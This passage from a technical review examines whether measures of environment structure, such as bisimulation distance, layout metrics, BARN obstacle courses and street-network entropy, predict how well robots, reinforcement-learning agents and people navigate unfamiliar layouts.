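A better measure would take account of whether the robot ends up somewhere equivalent. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves equivalent. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this is too strict, since a tiny error in one estimated probability can make two equivalent states count as different. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define it between a state s in one environment and a state s′ in another:

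d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γW(P₁(s, a), P₂(s′, a)) }

R is the reward, P is the distribution of next states, and the maximum is over actions. W is the Wasserstein distance, with d as the distance between states. This makes the definition circular, but one can calculate d by setting it to zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until d converges. The best achievable values of the two states differ by at most d.

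Suppose an elevator used to let the robot out at the left door of a lobby and now lets it out at the right door, but the rest of the trip is equivalent from either door. The total variation is 1, but the bisimulation distance is 0. Tao and colleagues proved that their distance never exceeds a corresponding bound based on total variation. They also bounded the loss of a transferred policy by combining this distance with any shortfall the policy already had in its original environment.

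Still, the distance can greatly overstate the effect of a change in layout. For example, suppose a robot can only move forward along a corridor and earns a reward of 1 on arrival. If it arrives after 10 steps in one building and 11 in the other, the values are 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895, a difference of 0.009. But the distance compares rewards step by step, so it counts the early reward and the late one as separate discrepancies and comes to about 1.80, which is about 200 times the real difference and more than the robot can earn in total.

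Computing the distance also takes a lot of computation. Ferns and colleagues estimate that the work grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. Halving the width of the cells on a floor plan creates four times as many cells, which means more than 256 times the work. The calculation also requires the rewards, so the distance isn't strictly a measure of structure. The same two floors might be close for a delivery robot and far apart for a cleaning robot.

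### Similar environments that are hard to learn from

Finding one policy that works across a family of environments can be intractable, even when the environments are closely related. Malik and colleagues proved this for environments that share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, and differ only in their rewards, by an amount on the order of 1/H. Each environment is easy to solve on its own, a single policy is optimal from the starting point in all of them, and the learner can query a simulator at any state. Malik and colleagues call this combination of similar environments and a shared optimal policy Weak Proximity.

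In the worst case, the number of queries still grows exponentially with the episode length H or with the number of features describing each state and action, whichever gives the lower count. The proof uses a branching tree in which the small differences in reward hide the one route that is good everywhere. With two choices at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ routes, and the learner may have to try a large share of them. The same result holds if the rewards are identical and the transition probabilities differ by around 1/H. When the differences are much smaller than 1/H, the simulation lemma applies and the problem becomes trivial.

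A condition called Strong Proximity makes the problem tractable again. It requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. Suppose a robot's best route from the loading dock to the ward is the same in two hospitals. This satisfies the shared-policy part of Weak Proximity. Strong Proximity also requires that if someone pushes the robot into a side corridor, the same next move is good in both hospitals.

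When this condition holds and the environments share deterministic transitions, a simple algorithm works. At each step, it samples some environments, estimates how much each action would eventually earn in each one, and takes the action with the highest average. The number of samples it needs per step grows roughly with H² instead of exponentially. The guarantee requires the environments to agree on what the agent should do, but it doesn't depend on how much their rewards differ.

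This theorem is about how hard it is to train an agent, and the families that make training hard were built for the proof, so it doesn't rule out predicting how an existing robot will do in an ordinary building. The positive result is also narrow. It doesn't cover a refurbished floor where a wall has moved, because that changes the transitions. Malik and colleagues suggest that the result might apply to driving in different countries if something translated each country's traffic signs into a common meaning, but they add that this translation usually has to be learned.

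### Arguments against a single distance

It would be convenient to have one table of distances between buildings or cities for all agents and both directions. There are three arguments against such a table, though each has a reply.

Moving a single wall can reverse the best route while the overall statistics stay the same. Suppose a hospital floor has 100 junctions and 150 open stretches of corridor, including a ring 100 meters around with no shortcuts across it. A robot travels from the dock to the ward, which is 40 meters away going left and 60 meters going right, so it has learned to turn left. Workers then move a partition from another corridor to the ring, blocking it 30 meters to the left of the dock. The floor still has 150 open stretches, an average degree of 3 and 51 loops. If the two corridors run in the same direction, its orientation entropy is unchanged too. But a robot that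 turns left will now go 30 meters, come back, and then go 60 meters the other way, traveling 120 meters instead of 60. If it never learned to back out of a dead end, it won't reach the ward.

The reply is to measure the change locally. If destinations are spread evenly around the ring, the best first move from the dock has changed for 20% of them, those between 30 and 50 meters to the left. This calculation needs only the two maps and a list of trips, and it comes closer to what Strong Proximity requires than any average over the floor. It also requires matching each position on one map to a position on the other, which is easy after a refurbishment but not for a different hospital. For a different hospital, one would have to compare smaller pieces, such as individual junctions and their surroundings, with those in the training buildings.

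A map and its mirror image have the same network, isovist areas, clearances and orientation entropy, so all of these measures would give the mirrored map a novelty of zero. Yet the drone that learned to begin with a right turn would do as badly on a mirrored copy of its track as on an unfamiliar one. In a city where traffic keeps right, mirroring the streets but not the traffic rules would replace each right turn on a route with a left turn across oncoming cars.

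A measure can easily include what is missing by counting left and right turns separately and recording which side traffic keeps to and which turns cross an oncoming lane. Tao and colleagues' distance already distinguishes left from right, because it compares actions with the same name. It is harder to decide whether a measure should make this distinction. If developers flipped half of the training images and swapped the steering commands to match, a mirrored city might be no harder for that agent than the original. The novelty score would be correct if the flipped images were counted as extra training environments. But some networks treat left and right alike by design, and that can't be learned from any record of the training environments.

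Finally, transfer can work better in one direction than in the other, as it did for the agents trained in different parts of a room. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* reports that performance dropped when traffic-signal policies trained on light traffic had to handle heavy traffic. The distance between the two conditions is the same in both directions, so it can't show which direction is worse.

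However, part of this asymmetry may be due to one environment being harder than the other. The office robot described earlier succeeded in 95% of runs in its offices and 60% in the hospital, where the hospital robot succeeded in 65%. Suppose the hospital robot succeeds in 90% of runs in the offices. The generalization gap is then 35 points from the offices to the hospital and −25 points from the hospital to the offices, but the transfer loss is 5 points in both directions.

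Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to separate these effects. They split the score in environment y of a policy trained in environment x into four parts:

J(x → y) = C + f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)

C is the overall average, f(x) is the quality of policies trained in x, and g(y) is higher when y is easier. The last term, h(x, y), is the effect of the mismatch between x and y, and it is zero when they are the same. Substituting this into the definitions of the two losses gives

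Generalization gap = g(x) − g(y) − h(x, y)

Transfer loss = f(y) − f(x) − h(x, y)

Difficulty cancels out of the transfer loss. If h is symmetric, the transfer loss differs between the two directions only when one environment produces better policies than the other. In simulations of a balancing pole, a two-legged walking robot and crop management, Zhou and colleagues found that f was nearly constant and that h fell roughly linearly with the distance between environments. For tasks like these, a symmetric distance could predict transfer loss quite well.

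Where f isn't constant or h isn't symmetric, the measure has to be directional, like the coverage score described earlier. Suppose every junction in a warehouse is right-angled, but a fifth of those in a hospital are not. Training in the hospital then covers all of the warehouse's junctions, while training in the warehouse covers 80% of the hospital's. A robot trained in the warehouse may complete far fewer than 80% of its trips in the hospital, because if the unfamiliar junctions are scattered at random, only about 11% of ten-junction routes avoid them all.

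*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses coverage, but defines it as the set of environments in which a policy meets a required score. This definition is directed and relevant to an owner's decision, but finding the set requires running the agent in each environment or predicting its score there another way.

### Model-Based Transfer Learning

Model-Based Transfer Learning is a method that relies on a distance between environments to decide where to train. Suppose there are 50 versions of an intersection and enough computing time to train policies for 15 of them. Each of the 50 will then use whichever of the 15 policies works best there. Choosing the 15 well requires predicting how each policy would do in the other versions before training it. The method describes each version by a single number x, such as the length of the road, and assumes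 that the generalization gap grows in proportion to the difference:

J(x → x) − J(x → x′) = θ|x − x′|

The slope θ is the performance lost per unit of difference. A second model, a Gaussian process, predicts J(x → x) for versions where no policy has been trained yet. It interpolates between the results so far and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The method then trains a policy on the version for which the two models together predict the largest possible improvement across all versions, and repeats.

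The paper tested this in 22 families of simulated environments. Ten involved controlling a traffic signal, driving through intersections with low emissions, or advising human drivers on their speed or acceleration. Each of these families had 40 or 50 versions. In the signal experiments, for example, road length varied from 0.1 to 5 times a default of 750 meters. The other twelve involved balancing a pole, swinging up a pendulum, or making two simulated animals walk or run. Each of these had 100 versions, in which one physical property ranged from 0.1 to 10 times its default. The table gives average scores, rescaled so that 1 is best.

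| Training strategy | Traffic | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for every version | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| One policy for all versions | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| 15 versions chosen at random | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| 15 chosen using the linear gap alone | 0.747 | 0.890 |
| 15 chosen by Model-Based Transfer Learning | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| 15 chosen with all transfer results known | 0.785 | 0.930 |

The method beat both of the usual approaches, a separate policy for every version and one policy for all. It needed an average of 2 to 18 trained policies, depending on the family, to match the better of the two. But this is weak evidence that distance predicts transfer. Most of the advantage comes from training several policies and using the best one in each version, since choosing the 15 at random did nearly as well. The full method improved on random choice by only about a quarter as much as choosing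 with all the results known. Choosing by the linear gap alone, with training performance assumed to be the same everywhere, was no better than random.

Policies transferred from other environments also did better on average than policies trained in the target environment, so transfer losses in these experiments were often negative. The paper attributes this to unreliable training, which sometimes fails after a small change in the environment.

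The paper also compared the predicted gaps with the observed ones. In many families the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5, so the straight line accounted for 9% to 25% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for some of the low-emission driving tasks and close to zero for some of the running tasks. The observed gaps departed from the line in several ways. Changing the speed limit in the signal experiments made little difference to transfer, so the slope was close to zero. Changing the volume of traffic had a one-sided effect. For road length, the only one of the 22 variables that describes a layout, policies transferred well within a range of lengths and poorly outside it, which is more like a step than a slope.

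The formula is also likely to be inaccurate near the training environment. It describes an upside-down V, with performance falling at the same rate on both sides of x. If performance changes smoothly with x′, it can't have such a sharp peak. Either the policy does slightly better on one side of x and slightly worse on the other, or the curve is flat at x and the loss at first grows with the square of the difference between x and x′.

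Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, show that training data from one context can approximate a policy's value in a nearby one, provided that the rewards and equations of motion vary smoothly with context and the agent knows how they respond to a small change. The error bound grows with the square of the distance between the contexts. This suits friction or mass, which can change by any small amount, but not a doorway, which is either open or walled up. The guarantee also limits the discount factor γ, which has to be below 0.5 if nearby states stay equally far apart after each step and the policy's actions change as fast as the states do. A reward ten steps ahead then counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, so the guarantee would hardly apply to a trip across a hospital.

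Later work by Zhou and colleagues relaxes the straight-line assumption, which they note is a special case of their four-part formula with one context variable and equal difficulty everywhere. They allow several variables and estimate a separate slope for each variable in each direction, so an increase in traffic can matter more than a decrease. They also add a simpler method that uses only symmetric distances. Their program chooses between the two methods by checking whether the results so far suggest that policy quality is constant and that performance falls off in both directions.

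The combined program averaged 0.29 over four families, compared with 0.17 for the older method, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best step-by-step choice made with all results known scores 1. The symmetric method did best on the walking robot and the crops. At traffic intersections, where volume, signal timing and the share of automated cars all varied, it scored 0.49, worse than random choice at 0.53, while the method with separate slopes scored 0.58. Zhou and colleagues tested no more than three context variables in these simulations, and a floor plan would take far more to describe.

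*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning*, from a team that includes several of the same researchers, drops distance from the prediction entirely. It starts from one pretrained policy, trains several specialized copies, and fits a curve to each copy's score in each environment as training continues:

Score = L ± Be^(−dy)

Here y is the amount of extra training, L is the level at which the score settles, B sets the size of the change, and d sets its speed. The plus or minus sign allows a copy to improve in some environments and get worse in others. These curves can account for quirks that no map shows, but fitting them requires running every copy in every environment, so they can't predict the score in a building that no agent has entered.

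## Studies that predict performance from the layout alone

Someone who can't run an agent in a new building can estimate how well it would do there from results in other buildings. Researchers score many environments on structural measures, record how well an agent does in each, and fit a model that predicts performance from the measures. They have done this on a fairly large scale for people playing a game, two robot planners and mapping software. These studies didn't compare agents with different training, so they show how well structure predicts difficulty but not whether novelty matters.

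### People in Sea Hero Quest

Yesiltepe and colleagues analyzed Sea Hero Quest, a boat game. Nearly 3.9 million people finished at least its first level. The study used data from the 10,626 who completed all 45 wayfinding levels and gave their age, gender and nationality. In each level, the player studies a map with numbered checkpoints, closes it, and steers to the checkpoints in order from memory. If the player takes too long, an arrow appears that points straight at the goal.

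The game recorded each boat's position twice a second, and the difficulty of a level is

D = (median path length − shortest path length) / shortest path length

If the shortest path anyone took was 100 units long and the median was 140, the difficulty is 0.4. Dividing by the shortest path keeps long levels from counting as hard just because they are long. The score measures only extra distance, so stopping at a junction to think doesn't raise it. It also can't reflect failure, because everyone in the sample finished every level.

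With 58 measures and only 45 levels, ordinary regression can fit the data perfectly and still predict nothing. Yesiltepe and colleagues used the lasso, which chooses the coefficients β that minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the difficulty of level i and xᵢ is its list of measures. The second term penalizes every nonzero coefficient, so a measure keeps one only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty. The researchers chose the penalty λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the levels and checking it on the rest. They first ran the lasso separately on four families of measures, which left 13, then on those 13 together, which left eight.

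| Measure | Correlation with difficulty | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 0.76 | Yes |
| Loops | 0.76 | Yes |
| Checkpoints to visit | 0.74 | Yes |
| Share of the level visible from the start | −0.54 | No |
| Clear weather (no fog) | −0.48 | Yes |
| Integration of path segments | −0.41 | Yes |

The other three measures that remained were navigable area, orientation entropy and metric reach, which is the total length of path within a set distance. Higher values of all three went with greater difficulty. Two of the eight measures, fog and the number of checkpoints, describe the task or the conditions rather than the layout. The number of checkpoints alone accounts for about 55% of the variation in difficulty (0.74²), almost as much as the best layout measure (58%).

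Decision points and loops also measure nearly the same thing. In a connected network with D three-way junctions and E dead ends, the number of loops is (D − E)/2 + 1, so adding two junctions without adding a dead end creates another loop. We therefore can't tell from the correlations whether players got lost because they had more choices to make or went around in circles. Some architects had expected loops to help, since a person who takes a wrong turn can keep going and end up back where they started. A robot with a map might well benefit from loops when a corridor is blocked.

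Intelligibility, the correlation between how much is visible from a place and how central that place is, did not predict difficulty, even though the designers had deliberately varied it and expected the less intelligible layouts to be harder. Yesiltepe and colleagues suggest that other features, such as the number of decision points, may have had a much larger effect. They also describe a 2003 study of two American hospitals by Haq and Girotto, in which intelligibility predicted how well people sketched maps and pointed to unseen places, but not how well they found their way. The more intelligible hospital had most of its destinations along one very long corridor, so a small mistake meant a lot of walking back.

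Testing 58 measures on 45 levels risks chance findings. With this sample size, a correlation above about 0.29 is significant at p < 0.05, and if 58 independent measures were unrelated to difficulty, about three would still pass that threshold. Correcting for 58 tests raises the threshold to about 0.48. Decision points, loops and checkpoints pass easily, visible area passes, fog is borderline and integration falls short. Because many of the measures overlap, this correction is stricter than necessary, so chance is unlikely to explain the strongest correlations.

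The list of eight measures is much less reliable. When two measures carry nearly the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and changing a few levels could reverse the choice. That may be why it dropped visible area despite its correlation of −0.54. The levels also weren't a random sample of layouts. The designers put the less intelligible ones later in the game, when players had more practice, and added or removed dead ends when a level seemed too easy or too hard. Most importantly, Yesiltepe and colleagues report no prediction error for levels that weren't used to choose the measures. Their results are good evidence that layout affects how easily people get lost, but they don't show how accurately the eight measures would predict the difficulty of a new level.

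The lasso also selected different layout measures for different groups of players. It kept the number of decision points for women but not for men, and one version of integration for women and players over 40 but not for men or younger players. Other research on the same game has linked performance to the kind of streets people grew up with. Difficulty therefore depends partly on who is navigating, even among humans.

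### Two planners on 300 obstacle courses

Perille and colleagues built the BARN dataset to answer a similar question for wheeled robots. Their program fills 15% to 30% of the cells in a grid at random, then repeatedly fills any cell that has at least five filled neighbors out of eight and clears any cell that has at most one. After two to four rounds, the scattered cells merge into clumps that look a little like real obstacles. The program discards any map with no route across it. The dataset contains 300 obstacle courses, 25 for each of twelve combinations of settings.

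Two planners then each drove a simulated Jackal, a four-wheeled robot about half a meter long, through every course five times, for 3,000 runs in total. The Dynamic Window Approach (DWA) samples many combinations of speed and turning rate, scores each for safety and progress, and carries out the best. Elastic Bands (E-Band) starts with a planned route and bends it away from obstacles like a stretched rubber band. Programmers wrote the rules for both planners, so neither had training environments, and structural novelty doesn't apply to them.

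The difficulty of a course was the average time per meter over its ten runs, with 30 seconds added for each run in which the robot failed to reach the goal. On a 5-meter route, one failure in ten runs adds 0.6 seconds per meter to the average. The planners averaged 3.30 and 3.24 seconds per meter, with standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.38, so a single failure could affect the score more than an ordinary difference in speed. On a course with a high score, the robot might always be slow, or it might usually be quick but sometimes get stuck.

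Perille and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict this score from their five measures of how tight and winding the route is. The network's error was 0.10 seconds per meter, or half a second on a 5-meter route. The paper doesn't give a separate error for simulated courses withheld from training, which matters because a network with two layers of 64 neurons has about 4,600 adjustable weights, enough to memorize much of a set of 300 examples.

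The stronger test used five new courses, generated in the same way and built out of cardboard boxes. Each planner drove a real Jackal through each course five times, for 50 runs in total, this time without a map. A line fitted to actual against predicted times had a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of almost zero, so the predictions were about right on average in both easy and hard courses. But the slope doesn't show how far individual courses lie from the line, and with only five courses, even a correlation of 0.87 isn't significant at the 5% level.

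When the predicted time rose by 1 second per meter, the actual time rose by 1.17 seconds per meter for DWA and 0.74 for E-Band. These slopes average 0.96, so the near-perfect overall slope comes from combining two planners, neither of which followed the prediction that closely. DWA was better on the easy courses but more sensitive to tight spaces, as it had been in simulation. Predictions from the same five measures can therefore rank courses reasonably well for both planners but be wrong about how much harder one course is than another. A learned policy could have a different slope or a different ranking of courses.

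### Mapping errors in 100 buildings

A robot that enters an unknown building often has to map it while working out its own position on that map, a problem called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). In *Predicting Performance of SLAM Algorithms*, Luperto, Castelli and Amigoni (2021) tried to predict from the floor plan alone how large a robot's position errors would be. They used two standard programs that work from laser scans, GMapping and KartoSLAM. Like the BARN planners, these programs are not learned policies.

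They ran GMapping in simulations of 100 real buildings and KartoSLAM in 80 of them. Most were schools, offices and university buildings, with floor areas from about 100 to over 30,000 square meters. Results varied between runs, so they repeated the exploration of each building an average of 36 times, for more than 3,500 runs with each program. To score a run, they picked random pairs of moments and compared the robot's actual movement between them with the program's estimate. They discarded and repeated any run in which the robot got stuck, so the model predicts how accurate a completed map will be, not whether the robot will complete one.

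Their most useful measure, the Voronoi traversal distance, is how far a virtual robot travels to see all of a building's Voronoi graph. This graph is a network of lines that stay as far as possible from the nearest walls, like the center lines of corridors. The robot starts near the middle of the building, marks every part of the graph it can see, then goes to the nearest part it hasn't seen and repeats. The calculation takes less than four minutes on a laptop. It doesn't involve running the mapping software, so the distance is still a structural measure.

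A straight line based on this distance alone accounted for 83% of the variation in GMapping's average position error and 76% of KartoSLAM's. These figures come from five-fold cross-validation, so each prediction is for a building left out of the fit. Predictions for GMapping were typically off by 14.5 cm, while its average position error differed between buildings by up to about 1.8 meters. Of these three studies, only this one reports prediction accuracy over a large set of withheld environments. The researchers chose the measure using the same buildings, but a straight line with a single input leaves little room for overfitting.

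Luperto and colleagues also tried more obvious measures of a building's complexity: its area and perimeter, the number of rooms, and several measures of the network of rooms, including betweenness and closeness centrality. They found that these weren't highly correlated with the quality of the map, because these measures ignore what the robot has to do in the building. Using the distance the robot had actually traveled raised the figure for GMapping only from 83% to 91%. The Voronoi graph therefore seems to succeed mostly because it estimates how far the robot will have to go, which is valuable when nobody has planned the route.

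More complicated models added little. Regression on several measures at once improved predictions only slightly. A Gaussian process, which can fit curves, raised the figure for average position error from 83.0% to 83.4% for GMapping and from 76% to 82% for KartoSLAM, but it did worse than the straight-line fit on some other quantities, such as how much KartoSLAM's position error varied between runs.

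Luperto and colleagues also used the straight line to predict errors for two buildings outside the original hundred. They predicted 0.29 meters for a building in Freiburg and 0.47 meters for one in Bremen, and the simulations gave 0.35 and 0.53. Both predictions were too low, by 18% and 12%, but they correctly put the larger error in Bremen, even though the two buildings have similar structures. In a hall in Milan, a real robot with a similar sensor had a position error of 8.6 cm, compared with a prediction of 11.1 cm. Its rotation error was more than three times the prediction, which the researchers attribute mainly to the robot's poor estimates of its own turning.

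Predictions were less accurate for a robot with a different sensor. The training robot's laser covered 270 degrees, while that of a robot in a public dataset covered only about 80. The second robot's position error was 0.19 meters in an empty hall, against a prediction of 0.13, and 0.27 meters in the same hall with furniture, against a prediction of 0.14. A change of sensor can thus matter as much as a change of building. Furniture is a further problem because floor plans usually leave it out, as Luperto, Castelli and colleagues (2021) point out in a position paper with the same title.

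### Learned policies on the same obstacle courses

BARN seems an ideal place to find out whether measures that work for classical planners also sort the failures of learned policies, because its maps are public and many teams have used them. Its organizers have held a competition since 2022 and publish reports titled *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*. Teams first run their software ten times on each of 50 unpublished simulated maps. The score for a run is

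success × OT / clip(AT, 2OT, 8OT)

Success is 1 if the robot arrives without a collision and 0 otherwise, AT is the actual time, and OT is the time the route would take at the top speed of 2 meters per second. The clip function raises times below 2OT to 2OT and lowers times above 8OT to 8OT. On a 10-meter route, OT is 5 seconds, so the robot scores 0.5 if it arrives within 10 seconds, 0.25 if it takes 20, and 0 if it hits something. The score adjusts for the route's length but not for how tight it is.

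According to Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), the best team that year scored 0.4975 out of a possible 0.5 in simulation. With a score this close to the maximum, results barely differ between maps, so a structural measure has almost nothing to explain. In the finals, held on real courses with only a few centimeters of clearance, the same team succeeded in 7 of 9 scored runs. The other finalists succeeded in 5, 3 and 0, although the team with no successes had scored 0.4814 in simulation. Teams made their first attempts without adjusting their software to the course, and only one of those 12 attempts succeeded. Some failures in the finals had nothing to do with layout. The second-placed team failed every run on the last course, but wireless interference kept it from connecting to its robot for most of that session.

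The year before, the ranking had changed even more between simulation and reality. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the winner succeeded in 7 of 9 runs in the finals after placing seventh in simulation with a score of 0.3558. The runner-up had scored 0.4873 in simulation but succeeded in only 3 of 9 runs in the finals. This is partly because the rules let the real robots graze a box without penalty as long as the box didn't move, and the winner did so several times.

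The competition also has little recent data on learned policies in the real courses. The organizers noted in their 2024 report that teams were taking up new machine-learning approaches, but in 2025 and 2026 every finalist used classical methods. According to Xiao and colleagues, this is because such tight courses demand precision and classical software is easy to adjust by hand.

Outside the competition, *CeDR-Nav* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared learned and classical methods on all 300 public maps. The paper's own policy, also called CeDR-Nav, learned by imitation from recordings of a smaller robot in one cluttered room, after a program rescaled the recordings to suit the Jackal. DRL-DCLP is a reinforcement-learning policy designed for robots of many sizes, and the end-to-end policy is a learned baseline included with BARN.

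| Method | Type | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | Classical | 53.0% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| E-Band | Classical | 55.0% | 12.7% | 32.3% |
| End-to-end | Learned | 50.7% | 49.0% | 0.3% |
| DRL-DCLP | Learned | 84.0% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| CeDR-Nav | Learned | 86.3% | 3.0% | 10.7% |

DWA and the end-to-end policy succeeded about equally often, but DWA's failures were mostly from running out of time, while the end-to-end policy's were almost always crashes. A measure that identifies the maps where DWA runs out of time may not identify those where the learned policy crashes. These results are averages over all the maps, however, so they don't show whether the two methods failed on the same ones.

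In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found that two learned policies each did worse in a different environment. They tested robots of five sizes in two unfamiliar, cluttered environments, and enlarged the maps for bigger robots to keep the difficulty similar. DRL-DCLP succeeded in 88.6% of runs in the first environment and 73.6% in the second, while CeDR-Nav succeeded in 93.0% and 96.8%. No single difficulty score could rank these environments correctly for both policies. It is unclear whether the reversal comes from the policies' training layouts or from another difference between the methods, since one learned by imitation and the other by trial and error.

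*Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause of failure. A robot without a map can enter a pocket where obstacles block every move toward the goal. To get out, it has to move away from the goal for a while, and it may never do so. On 100 of the harder BARN maps, the DRL-DCLP policy succeeded in 71.3% of runs and timed out in 21.0%. Adding a program that chooses intermediate destinations around the blocking obstacle, without retraining the policy, raised success to 86.0% and cut timeouts to 4.5%. The same policy had reached 88.0% success in earlier results with a planner that supplied a complete route.

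BARN's five measures are poorly suited to detecting these pockets because they describe a route that a planner has already found, which goes around the pocket. A map could therefore have a wide, fairly straight planned route and still trap a robot that heads directly for the goal. Corcoran and Lewis's navigability entropy is a more natural candidate because it counts how often heading toward the destination leads off the shortest route. It might predict DRL-DCLP's failures when the policy has no planned route to follow, but be almost useless when it has one.

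Some indirect evidence suggests that maps labeled as hard are also hard for this policy. DRL-DCLP succeeded on 84% of the full set of 300 maps in Wang and colleagues' tests and on 71% of the 100 harder maps in Gu and colleagues' tests. If the tests were comparable, it would have succeeded on about 90% of the other 200. But these were separate experiments, and differences in settings or in the use of a route planner could account for part of the gap.

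Neither paper breaks down the failures by the five measures, and a search found no study that does so for any learned policy. The closest match was *EffiTune* (2024), which divides BARN maps into easy, medium and difficult. It trains a program to adjust a navigation system's settings on maps of one difficulty level, then tests it on maps of the same level and other levels. This could show whether overall difficulty affects performance, but not which property of the layout is responsible.

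The missing analysis should take fairly little work. Researchers who have run a policy on all 300 maps could publish its success rate on each one, fit a model that predicts those rates from the layouts of some of the maps, and test it on the rest. With 300 maps, even a correlation of 0.12 would be significant at the 5% level. Repeating this for several policies trained on different layouts would also separate how hard a map is from how unfamiliar it is to the policy.

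Such a model would have to predict performance better than route length alone does. *BioVLN* (2026), a simulator for robots in biomedical laboratories, groups its tasks by the length of the shortest route. Two navigation methods had high success rates on routes under 3 meters, but on routes over 6 meters they succeeded 66.7% to 82.3% of the time, depending on the method and the set of scenes. The paper concludes that distance is the main source of difficulty in these single-room layouts. A constant risk of failure per meter could produce such a drop even if shape and clutter had no effect. If a robot has a 2% chance of failing on each meter, it will complete 94% of 3-meter trips and 82% of 10-meter trips.

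### Moving obstacles

BARN's measures don't account for movement, but the competition also has simulated courses with moving obstacles, called DynaBARN, which don't count toward the ranking. The best DynaBARN score in 2025 was 0.1125, from a team that scored 0.4611 on the static maps. In 2026, only one team scored above zero, with 0.1236 on DynaBARN and 0.4515 on the static maps. That team's software tracks up to ten moving obstacles and predicts where they will be over the next two seconds. The other teams' zeros are hard to interpret because teams could choose not to take part that year.

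A measure of difficulty for these courses would have to include how many things are moving and how fast. One simple option is the expected number of encounters, which is roughly

N = n × w × v × T

where n is the number of people per square meter, w is the combined width of a person and the robot, v is their typical speed relative to each other, and T is the length of the trip in seconds. In a ward with 0.05 people per square meter, a combined width of 1 meter and a relative speed of 1 meter per second, a robot would have about three encounters in a minute. If it drove at half the speed to be careful, the trip would take twice as long and it might have nearly six, since most of the relative speed comes from the people. The estimate treats people as moving at random, which they don't do in a corridor, and it requires data on how busy the ward is as well as a floor plan.

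The 2025 finals included a real version of the problem. After each static course, the robot entered an enclosure where six to ten small robots wandered at up to half a meter per second. Hitting one carried no penalty, and clearly avoiding one cut the team's time by 5%. The organizers left this part out in 2026 because of logistics. They plan to use only static courses for the foreseeable future because few teams had designed for moving obstacles.

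## Studies that train in one kind of layout and test in another

Testing agents with different training histories in the same layout separates the effect of novelty from the effect of difficulty, if the agents have the same design and amount of practice. But researchers have to train a separate agent for each kind of layout, so most of these experiments compare only a few agents. The study with by far the most subjects used people, whose training had taken place before the study.

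### People from gridded and irregular cities

Coutrot, Manley and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy of city street networks is associated with future spatial navigation ability*, used the boat game Sea Hero Quest to test whether people navigate best in layouts like those where they grew up. They analyzed 397,162 players from 38 countries who had finished at least 11 levels and given their age, gender, education and childhood surroundings. They based each player's score on the length of their routes on four early levels. To allow for skill with the controls, they divided these lengths by those from two tutorial levels that required no sense of direction.

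People who grew up outside cities did slightly better than people who grew up in them. The difference in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, was 0.09, or 0.13 when the researchers compared people of similar ages. At 0.13, a randomly chosen person raised outside a city would beat a randomly chosen person raised in one about 54% of the time. For comparison, g was 0.98 between players under 25 and players over 55, 0.44 between men and women, and 0.13 between people with and without higher education.

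The difference varied by country, from −0.03 in Romania (indistinguishable from zero) to 0.19 in the United States, where growing up in a city was equivalent to being about four years older. To explain this variation, Coutrot and colleagues calculated the orientation entropy of the streets in a one-kilometer square at the center of each country's ten largest cities, then averaged the results, weighted by population. The more grid-like a country's cities were, the worse its city-raised players did compared with its other players. The correlation across countries was −0.60 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.30). It remained after they controlled for national income per person, and stayed between −0.50 and −0.64 when they varied the size of the square and the types of street included.

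Grids might simply give children less practice at finding their way, so this doesn't yet show that novelty matters. Comparing levels of the game is a better test. Coutrot and colleagues took the roughly 10,000 players who had finished every level and divided them into those from seven countries with grid-like cities, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, and those from the other 31 countries. For each of 42 levels, they then estimated the advantage of having grown up outside a city.

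In the countries with grid-like cities, the advantage of people from outside cities increased with the entropy of the level (r = 0.57). In some of the most regular levels, people from cities did better. This reversal is the study's best evidence that familiarity matters, because a general difference in ability should favor the same group in every level.

However, the same pattern appeared in the other 31 countries (r = 0.44), and the two correlations did not differ significantly. If people do best in layouts like those of their childhood, the pattern should be weaker or even reversed among people from irregular cities. In the analysis of 45 levels described earlier, levels with higher entropy also tended to be harder, and harder levels may simply separate good navigators from bad ones more clearly.

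People from cities also did relatively well on short levels and relatively badly on long ones, and route length accounted for about twice as much of the variation between levels as entropy did. Coutrot and colleagues had expected this because people in city centers tend to make shorter trips. The effect of length could be another effect of familiarity, but it has nothing to do with how regular the streets are.

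It is also hard to infer cause from a survey, because nobody assigned children to cities at random, and families in cities differ from other families in many ways besides their streets. The entropy figure describes a whole country, so players from irregular Charlotte and gridded Chicago get the same figure. The correlation across countries rests on 38 data points, however many people played.

In a smaller follow-up, Coutrot and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that a game about boats favors people from the countryside. They made a version called City Hero Quest, in which players drive a car through streets, and had 599 Americans play five levels of each game. The advantage of growing up outside a city was 0.27 in the boat levels and 0.34 in the street levels. Where people lived at the time of the test had no significant effect. The researchers also asked these players which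 street they grew up on and found that the streets around city homes had lower entropy than those around other homes, which supports their explanation, at least for Americans.

### Robots trained on one kind of map

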